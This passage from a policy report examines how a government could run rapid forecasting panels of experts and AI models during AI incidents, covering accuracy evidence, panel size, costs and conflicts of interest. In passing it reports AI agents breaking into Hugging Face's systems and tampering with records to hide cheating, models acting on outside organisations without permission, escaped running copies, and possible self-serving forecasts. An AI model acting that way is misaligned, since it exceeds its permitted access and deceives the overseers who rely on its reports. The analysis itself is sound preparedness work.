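| Montserrat volcano committee | Yes, after the first years of the eruption | Scheduled meetings | Repeated questions, so a record can build up |
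| California earthquake council | Yes | Hours to a day | Too few large earthquakes to score |

Once a round has started, standing panels have not been consistently faster than improvised ones, since the length of a round is mostly the organisers' choice. McAndrew and Reich's improvised survey took two days, while the established platforms took 12 in 2021 because the organisers allowed that long.

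Standing panels save time before the first round. McAndrew and Reich began their surveys nearly three weeks after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the Ebola interviews began more than a year after the outbreak did. For the mpox questions, forecasters made hundreds of predictions in less than a week on a platform that already had more than 15,000 registered forecasters. The California council answered in hours. In the Hugging Face case, five days passed between the public disclosure and OpenAI's statement that the agents were its own, so a panel that took three weeks to recruit would have missed that period.

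There is much less evidence that standing panels are more accurate. No study has compared a standing panel with an improvised one on the same questions from the first day of an emergency. The nearest comparison is from early May 2020, when McAndrew and Reich's experts and the Metaculus crowd both forecast US deaths by the end of the year. The experts' median was 256,000 and the crowd's was 197,000, and both 80% ranges contained the final count of about 337,000. The experts were closer, but this was one question, and by then their improvised panel had been working together for 11 weeks.

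Practice is the most plausible reason for a standing panel to be more accurate. The US experts' first four forecasts of cases were their worst, and they made them in the weeks when a warning would have been most valuable. A panel that had practised beforehand might have avoided some of those errors if the later improvement came from feedback, but practice would have made little difference if it came from better data. McAndrew and Reich recommend training a pool of expert forecasters in advance, but their study can't separate the two explanations.

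The record probably also makes both kinds of panel look better than they are, since researchers are more likely to write up a panel that produced something useful than one that collapsed after two weeks. A government could get better evidence cheaply by running a drill in which it puts the same questions about a real, unfolding incident to its trained panel and to specialists it phoned that morning, then scores both groups' answers.

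## How well people and AI models forecast AI events

Outbreak forecasters do fairly well while a trend continues and poorly when it changes. Their skill may not carry over to AI, where progress has been unusually fast and the events officials worry about have few precedents. The best test so far of human forecasters on AI is a 2022 tournament, whose participants badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AI models have since become about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions, so a government could now put them on a panel too.

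### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament had 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century.

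By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

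The groups tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
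| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but the experts had given them about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95.

The four questions do not show that experts are generally better at forecasting AI. All of them depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one test than four. If progress had stalled, the superforecasters would have looked better. But their records in other subjects clearly did not make their forecasts accurate here. They also made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed most people's expectations.

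Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. As with epidemics, raising every estimate would have corrected some errors and worsened others.

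Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, and none that it beat the trend formula.

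Expert surveys have also shifted toward faster AI progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. If experts' forecasts were unbiased, a revision that large should be rare.

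### A monthly panel of AI experts

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), probably the closest thing to a standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and other fields, along with answers from about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to continue the panel for three years. It corrected its first report after critics objected to how it had presented the answers to one question.

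LEAP has a standing panel but does not survey it rapidly. Its ninth survey was open from 19 May to 10 June 2026, longer than the time between Hugging Face's discovery of the intruder and OpenAI's public statement. That survey's questions came closest to those an official would ask about an AI incident, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers.

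Members estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters also said that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Members most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

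The experts' median date for the US, UK or EU to restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds was 2030, with a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Many officials would have considered the question answered, so panel organisers should ask the people who will use a forecast which actions they would count.

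The survey also asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The last column shows what losses would be if they kept growing at that rate, about 27% a year.

| Year | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | 2022–25 trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
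| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the experts expected losses in 2031 to be well below the trend. They may be right, since few things grow at 27% a year for long, but in the 2022 tournament people did not beat the formula that extends a trend. The FBI publishes the loss figure every year, so this will be one of the first LEAP questions that anyone can score against a simple baseline.

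The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP yet. The panel released its first results only in November 2025, and most of its questions are about 2030 or later. Until some of those questions resolve, LEAP can show what experts believe but not how accurate their forecasts are.

### AI models against the best human forecasters

The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction websites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The human forecasts date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each answered a set of questions once. AI systems have answered new questions since then, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

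In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability.

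"Indistinguishable" means the difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to one side would occur about 41% of the time. The institute warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and that the results fit a tie better than an AI win. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

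In a *LEAP* survey published in February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. A tie in July 2026 suggests that people may again have underestimated AI, although beating the score is harder than matching it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of the superforecasters who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little, partly because the institute tests so many systems that one would eventually beat the score by luck.

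Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, still makes two serious objections. First, the 2024 superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although earlier research had found that teams do better than individuals. Second, ForecastBench includes a recent market price in its market questions, so a system could score well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

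*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a discussion forum, calculates what copying is worth. ForecastBench converts a Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100 by subtracting its square root from 1 and multiplying by 100, so always answering 50% earns 50 points. The table gives the scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
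| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models were barely better than a coin toss when they weren't shown the market price, and less accurate than the price itself when they were. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

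The low score without a market price probably understates what current AI can do, because the tested models had no search tools and the best entries do. The superforecasters also had the market prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". These scores therefore don't show how well either superforecasters or current AI would forecast without a market price, and there will usually be none in the first hours of an AI incident.

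*Not So Fast* also describes a test in which the *Financial Times* used an AI system to forecast US interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Such trackers exist because investors follow interest rates closely, but there are no market trackers for AI companies' unreported incidents.

Metaculus provides a better test because it hides the human forecasts from the bots (AI systems that enter its tournaments). In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picked using other questions. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where each probability is the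 one given to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would typically have given to what happened if the professionals had given it 70%.

| Season | Bots' score per question | Bots' probability when professionals gave 70% |
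|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer gap between the two teams was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that does not prove they are equally good. In spring, the uncertainty range ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have had a modest advantage.

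Individual professionals were still ahead of individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A combined forecast from all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than one from the best ten bots, so a government can't make up for weak models by adding more of them.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI. AFP reported that AI systems took the first two places when the contest ended in September.

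### Automated forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website with AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks. AIRO uses the four models that score highest on an index of general ability, with at most one from each model family, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits a probability with a short explanation. AIRO takes the unweighted median of the four probabilities and repeats the process every week, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

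The models gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than LEAP's experts had given on a similar question a few months earlier. Catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Event | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
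| A catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| A catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because that median is the average of the middle two estimates and neither could exceed 7.5%, both must have been at least 4.5%. Only Opus 5 gave a lower estimate, slightly below that of the human experts. If one of the middle two models had answered like Opus 5, the median would have fallen to between 3% and 4.5%. With only four models, the choice of models can affect the median as much as any event that week.

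AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecast how capable the best AI would be in March 2027, then assumed faster progress, to a level it had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

Nobody knows yet whether the models or the LEAP experts are closer to the truth. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a similar figure. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since they learned from much of the same text, probably including published estimates of these risks.

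### What AI models would add to a panel in an emergency

AIRO does not forecast individual incidents, and some of its thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, far exceed the harm from an incident like the Hugging Face breach. But an official could submit questions through the same software on the day an incident came to light.

The main advantage of AI models over human panels is the number of forecasts they can produce. Suppose a government has 12 questions about an incident and wants answers under five different assumptions, such as whether the developer has found every running copy of the model. That makes 60 forecasts. A panel of 20 people would have to produce 1,200 answers, which at five minutes each is 100 hours of work. AI models could produce all 60 forecasts in minutes and redo them at any hour when a new fact arrived. Builders of the best bots in Metaculus's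 autumn 2025 season spent about $1.40 per question, so 60 questions would cost about $84.

A panel could use the models' answers as a first estimate while its human members are still reading the notice, or as a baseline for them to beat. The organisers could also use the models' many answers to choose questions for the human members. If the models' answer to a question barely changes across the five assumptions, the human members need not answer it under all five.

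However, the models' errors may be shared. When researchers had leading models predict the results of a football tournament, the models agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so a majority vote added nothing. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then averaging them leaves this share of the error variance:

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ

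With four independent models (ρ = 0), a quarter of the variance remains. If the correlation is 0.8, 85% remains, and the four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A hundred such models would be equivalent to only about 1.25. These correlations are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for questions about AI incidents. An organiser could estimate them from practice questions, and should do so before treating close agreement between models as a reason for confidence.

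Four models searching the web in the week of the Hugging Face breach would all have read the same early reports of one or two agents. A human panel that includes someone from a company's testing team has at least one source that is not on the web.

The other problem is that a model on the panel may be involved in the incident. All four of AIRO's models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies disclosed this year that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A government using AIRO's original line-up during an incident involving both companies would have had no model from an uninvolved developer.

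A model with the fault that caused the incident might give misleading answers about it. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents had tampered with records to hide their cheating, and a model could distort a forecast just as easily. The model's developer has an interest in its answers and controls its instructions and updates. Sending confidential details to the model would usually mean sending them to the developer's servers. And if the government ordered the developer to shut the model down, the panel would lose a member mid-round.

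No one has reported a model skewing a forecast to protect itself or its developer, but it seems no one has tested for this. A simple test would be to ask for the same forecast several times with the company names swapped. If a model gives its own developer a lower chance of a second escape than it gives a rival on the same facts, the organisers should not use it for questions about that developer.

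A government could reduce the other risks by arranging access beforehand to models from at least three developers. One of these could be a freely downloadable model run on its own machines, as Hugging Face advises. The organisers would decide how much weight to give the models relative to people when they build and score the panel.

Testing the models beforehand is harder than testing people. An organiser can't use the Hugging Face breach as a practice question for a model trained on news from after July 2026, because the answer may be in its training data. Telling the model to ignore that information does not work well. Practice questions for models therefore have to be about events that have not happened yet, which is another reason to start early.

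### Questions with a record and questions without one

The evidence so far is much more informative about some of an official's questions than about others. It is more useful for a question like "Will another developer disclose a similar event in the next 30 days?" because forecasters can count past disclosures, the answer is known within weeks, and a government could ask the question again every month.

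The rule of succession shows how quickly such a record becomes useful. It estimates the chance of an event by taking the number of times it has happened, adding one, and dividing by the number of opportunities plus two. On 21 July there were no earlier periods to count, so the rule gave 1/2, or 50%. In each of the next three 30-day periods, Anthropic disclosed at least one new case of its models acting on outside organisations without permission, so by mid-October the rule gave (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. That estimate may be too high, because the companies' searches of old records were inflating the count. A panel member who knows how far the searches have got could make a better estimate.

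Forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe have no such record. For an earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Even after long discussion, one group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%, a more than 160-fold difference. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly favour either group. If the 20% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first ten would be about 97%, compared with above 99.9% on the other view.

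In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so an official can't use that accuracy to decide whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe to believe.

Forecasts of catastrophe also depend heavily on how the word is defined. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but LEAP counted only events that kill more than a tenth of the world's population. The two panels therefore probably disagreed less about AI than these figures suggest. An official who asks a panel for "the risk of catastrophe" without defining it could get either figure.

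Nearly all the scored evidence comes from questions about benchmark results, economic data, sport, interest rates and current affairs, where forecasters have a past record to draw on. Some questions were close to AI policy. In the spring, for example, Metaculus's bots and professionals forecast whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, which it was. But none of the tests included questions about an ongoing AI incident, with officials waiting for an answer the same day. Epidemic panels in that position mostly guessed too low, and the 2022 tournament suggests that people would also underestimate what an AI system can do.

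RAND researchers directed language models to draft the report by Sarma and colleagues, who say the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. They recommend using long-range forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and asking how the probabilities would change under different decisions. They also want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about, which is hard to reconcile with using a panel of models from two AI companies.

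During an incident, the organisers can often replace a question on which forecasters have no track record with nearer-term questions on which they do. For example, an official worried that a runaway model will cause a catastrophe could ask how likely it is that someone will find a working copy after the developer says it has stopped them all, and how much a government shutdown order today would reduce that probability.

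## Recruiting, paying and scoring the members

A government that wants ten good answers within a few hours probably needs about 40 people on its list, because many will be asleep, travelling or busy with the incident itself. Accuracy improves slowly beyond ten answers.

### How many answers a panel needs

Charles Dillon analysed 626 yes-or-no questions for Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower (better), but the uncertainty range, from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, includes no effect. Because popular questions may be easier, he also followed 163 questions as more people answered them.

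| Forecasters so far | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Going from four forecasters to eight improved the score by about 0.036, and going from eight to 32 improved it by only half as much. Even that smaller gain may be overstated, because later forecasters sometimes had newer information.

Results from the outbreak hubs are similar. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, found that every combination of four or more models beat the simple baseline. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2%, but it cut the spread between better and worse combinations by 56.5%. An official has one panel and can't tell in advance whether it is a good one, so the narrower spread matters more than the 2% improvement.

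Extra members add little because people tend to make the same mistakes. Under the formula for correlated errors in the last section, if the correlation between members' errors is 0.3 (an invented figure), averaging ten answers leaves 37% of a single member's error variance and averaging 40 leaves 32%. Adding more members cannot bring it below 30%.

Good forecasters share errors too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses 6,608 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. If the errors of the most accurate tenth had been independent, three of them would all have been wrong on 0.15% of questions, but they were all wrong on 2.95%. Forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. Teams may not have formed at random, so seeing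 each other's forecasts may not be the cause. Still, the result suggests that organisers can train everyone the same way without adding shared errors, but should collect first estimates privately.

Organisers should use track records when they recruit forecasters, and then count every answer they get. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forum post, cites a 2014 study by Mannes of 90 data sets in which a select group did slightly better than a larger crowd. In the hubs, Fox and colleagues found that groups of models chosen for their joint record beat random groups of the same size 88% of the time. Becker and colleagues found no clear gain from choosing the best recent performers, but this is compatible with Fox's result because they compared their selected models with an ensemble of all the available models.

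### How long the list must be

In McAndrew and Reich's survey of COVID-19 experts, 41 people answered at least once, and an average of 18.6 (45%) answered each week, with two days to respond. Paid members should respond more reliably, but a deadline of a few hours will exclude more of them. The table gives the chance of getting at least ten answers if each member responds independently with a probability of 45% or 30%.

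| Members on the list | Each responds 45% of the time | Each responds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 5% |
| 30 | 93% | 41% |
| 40 | over 99% | 80% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because members don't become unavailable independently. Many will be away in the last week of December, and a large AI incident would occupy most of the security specialists at once.

Contracts help, but they don't guarantee enough models. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes an ensemble that a few institutes produced under contract to the government. It contained an average of 3.03 models, fewer than the four that Fox and colleagues recommend. By contrast, the open hubs drew 67 teams in the US and 48 in Europe.

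An open website cannot reliably replace a list of recruited members. After the Hugging Face breach, Metaculus asked whether anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken the weights of any OpenAI model, the files that would let someone else run it. Any government would want to know the answer, but the page showed only 14 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 7%.

### Whom to recruit

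No study has tested the best mix for an AI incident. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, while experts did much better on AI, so a panel should include both. One reasonable division of 40 places is:

- 14 AI specialists, at least five of whom have tested advanced models inside a developer
- 10 security responders, who investigate break-ins for a living and know how attackers move between systems
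- 12 superforecasters or others with a long scored record
- 4 people who know the law, telecommunications or other infrastructure

The organisers should check how many members have each skill. If only two members have tested models inside a developer and each responds 45% of the time, there is a 30% chance that neither will answer. With five such members, the chance of no answer falls to 5%. Members with this experience would have mattered most in the Hugging Face case.

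Political balance may also matter. The forecasters at Sentinel, the group that watches for global catastrophes, are split about evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning. Its founders think this gives them credibility with readers on the right and makes their warnings seem more legitimate.

An international panel can have members awake at any hour. Suppose members live in San Francisco, London and Singapore and are awake from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. In winter, two of the three cities are awake at any hour, and it is always office hours in one of them. If a panel of 40 were divided evenly among the cities, about 26 members would always be awake. A panel based entirely in Washington would have almost none awake at 3 a.m. But a government will find it harder to share secrets with members abroad, especially those who are citizens of other countries. Two or three allied governments could reduce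 this problem by each recruiting part of the panel.

AI models can cover the night shift, and they should come from at least three developers for the reasons given in the last section. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and found that the most useful models were accurate and made different errors from the others. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models share more of their errors, so an organiser who picks the three highest-scoring models may get nearly the same forecast from each.

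Human members will probably consult AI models too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately ask a single authoritative source. If 20 members ask the same chatbot an official's question before answering, their combined answers may be little more informative than the chatbot's alone. Members should report which models they used, so the organisers can check whether those who used the same one gave similar answers.

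### A large centre or a small team

Zhang's *Early-warning Forecasting Center* would employ 50 to 1,000 people, most of whom would not be forecasters, including data engineers, professional news readers, project managers and people who turn vague worries into precise questions. The forecasters would work in three kinds of team. "Cold" teams would review every question once every three to 12 months. "Signal" teams would watch the news and data for changes and identify which probabilities those changes affected. "Hot" teams would then revise the estimates in under 24 hours. Zhang suggests recruiting people either for general ability with numbers, as hedge funds do, or for their forecasting record, and using high pay and prestige to attract them.

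Zhang did not estimate the cost. If each person cost $150,000 a year plus 30% for overheads, the smallest version would cost nearly $10 million a year.

Sentinel has tried something far smaller. In late 2024 its founders offered funders three yearly budgets, of about $346,000, $545,000 and $852,000. The cheapest would have paid for five forecasters and a reserve of 20 volunteers for emergencies. The most expensive would have added two forecasters, 10 reservists and an engineer. A year later the founders reported in *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025) that they were spending about $300,000 a year, including about $85,000 for five part-time forecasters. That was $17,000 each, which they said was below the market rate.

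| | Zhang's proposal | Sentinel, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 to 1,000 staff | 5 part-time forecasters and 9 reservists, some doing both |
| Watching for signals | Signal teams and data engineers | Language models screen millions of news items a week |
| Routine forecasts | Cold teams, every 3 to 12 months | A weekly brief |
| Urgent forecasts | Hot teams, in under 24 hours | The same forecasters |
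| Acting on a warning | Trusted decision-makers or a response unit | The reservists, now "somewhat inactive" |

Language models have made much of Zhang's signal team unnecessary. In 2025 Sentinel screened the news with half an engineer's time and about $500 a month in fees to AI companies. An AI incident network may need even less screening, because its usual trigger will be a notice from a company.

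Sentinel's emergency reserve suggests that a team without regular work can become inactive. Sentinel recruited nine "capable strays", people without conventional jobs who could drop everything in an emergency, and asked them to take part in occasional exercises. Its founders put less emphasis on emergency response in 2025 because money was short, and by July 2026 Sentinel called the team "somewhat inactive". Its forecasters, who have work every week and take turns leading it, have kept going. Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, an entry in an online newsletter catalogue, lists 108 issues of Sentinel's newsletter.

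In Sentinel's weekly briefs for May 2026, forecasters gave a 7% chance (range 5% to 8%) that OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.5 from the public before 2027 because of its use in cyberattacks. On 18 May they forecast 208 recorded deaths (range 185 to 230) in an Ebola outbreak by 13 June. Two weeks later there were already between 220 and 300 suspected deaths. Suspected and recorded deaths are different counts, so the forecast may not have missed, but the range looks too narrow for a new outbreak.

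Sentinel reported a Brier score of 0.1777 in November 2025 and does not appear to have published a newer one. That is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, and equals the score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always answers 77%. Its founders say they don't know what to compare the score with, since they do not choose questions by difficulty. Without a baseline on the same questions, nobody can tell how much skill the score reflects.

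### What a panel of 40 would cost

The estimate below is for a panel that the government calls six times a year. The figures for drills, the alert system and a senior salary come from Sentinel's published prices. The other figures are assumptions that a government can replace with its own.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Retainers | 40 members at $500 a month, for being on call and about four hours of practice | $240,000 |
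| Emergency work | 6 calls, 20 members each, 8 hours, $200 an hour | $192,000 |
| Drills | 3 at $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Permanent staff | 3 at $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Alert system | First year, including development | $130,000 |
| Legal advice and vetting | Allowance | $50,000 |
| AI models | Allowance | $10,000 |
| Overheads | 30% of the above | $335,000 |
| Total | | about $1.45 million |

This comes to about $240,000 per emergency. Halving the panel to 20 members would save only about a fifth of the total, because the staff and software would cost the same. Raising members' pay would change the total much more. Sentinel expected to pay outside experts about $2,000 a month, and at that rate the total would be about $2.4 million.

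Saving money on permanent staff would be risky because someone has to be awake to write the questions and call the members whenever a notice arrives. If three people share that duty, each is on call one week in three.

### Members who work for the developers

The public knows about the Hugging Face breach only because the two companies chose to disclose it, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. The people best able to interpret a company's short first notice work there or at a similar company. They may own its shares, and an honest estimate could damage their employer.

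Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard against conflicts of interest. Members list their employers, shareholdings and consulting work once a year and report changes when a round opens. This costs almost nothing and excludes nobody, but officials still have to guess how much an interest has affected an answer.

Recusal, in which members with an interest do not answer, removes their bias but also their knowledge, and it can exclude more of the panel than an official might expect. In July, staff at OpenAI's competitors could have answered questions about OpenAI. But they would have had a stake in the most useful question, which was whether another developer would disclose a similar escape. Anthropic, Meta and Google all did so within weeks. A strict recusal rule would have barred everyone in the industry from answering that question.

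A panel can also collect answers from members who have a stake in the result and report them separately. Suppose 11 independent members put the chance that a runaway model is still active at 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70%, for a median of 40%, and four employees of the developer each say 10%. Adding the employees lowers the median to 35% and the mean from 43% to 34%. The official should see 40% and 10% side by side and ask the employees for their reasons, because they may know something reassuring or may be protecting their company. Separate reporting makes the result less simple for the official and the employees less anonymous, since everybody can guess who is in a group of four.

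By default, it is probably best to report developer employees' answers separately on questions of fact and forecasts, and to recuse them from questions about what the government should do to their employer. Recruiting people who left a developer within the last two years would also help, though many of them still hold shares.

People outside the AI industry can also have conflicts of interest. One of Sentinel's forecasters also works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and another has worked for a hedge fund. Neither job is a reason to exclude someone from a public newsletter, but a panel that reads confidential notices needs stricter rules. A member who learns that a listed company's model has hacked a hospital could sell the company's shares, or bet on a prediction market, before the news is public. Members should agree not to trade or bet on anything connected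 with an open incident.

### Secrecy, clearance and legal protection

Members should sign a secrecy agreement when they join, covering the company's confidential details, the questions (which reveal what officials are worried about) and other members' answers. The agreement should also state when the secrecy ends, because members will want to discuss the incident once it is public, and academics will want to publish.

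The agreement does not release members from promises to their employers. An OpenAI employee who knows why an alert went off may be forbidden to tell a government panel. Before an emergency, the government could ask each developer to let named employees answer the panel's questions. A developer might refuse or choose the employees itself, and the organisers should tell officials if it does either.

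Security clearance usually takes months, so members who need it must apply when they join. Clearing all 40 would be slow and would exclude most foreigners. Clearing eight or ten and giving the rest an unclassified summary is cheaper, but the two groups then answer from different evidence. Reporting their answers separately can show whether the classified evidence affects the estimates. If the cleared members put the probability of an event at 60% and the others put it at 20%, that evidence probably matters. The gap can itself reveal something secret, so the organisers should decide beforehand who may see it.

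Members also need legal protection. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over their advice before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. California's suit against OpenAI shows that AI incidents can also end up in court, where lawyers may demand the panel's records. The government should cover members' legal costs and any damages arising from honest estimates, and store their names separately from their answers. It cannot promise that a court will never ask for these records, and should say so when recruiting.

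### Paying for honest answers

Suppose the organisers pay $100 × (1 − Brier score) for each question. A member who believes the chance is 70% can expect the following:

| Reported probability | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 70% | $79 |
| 80% | $78 |
| 90% | $75 |
| 100% | $70 |

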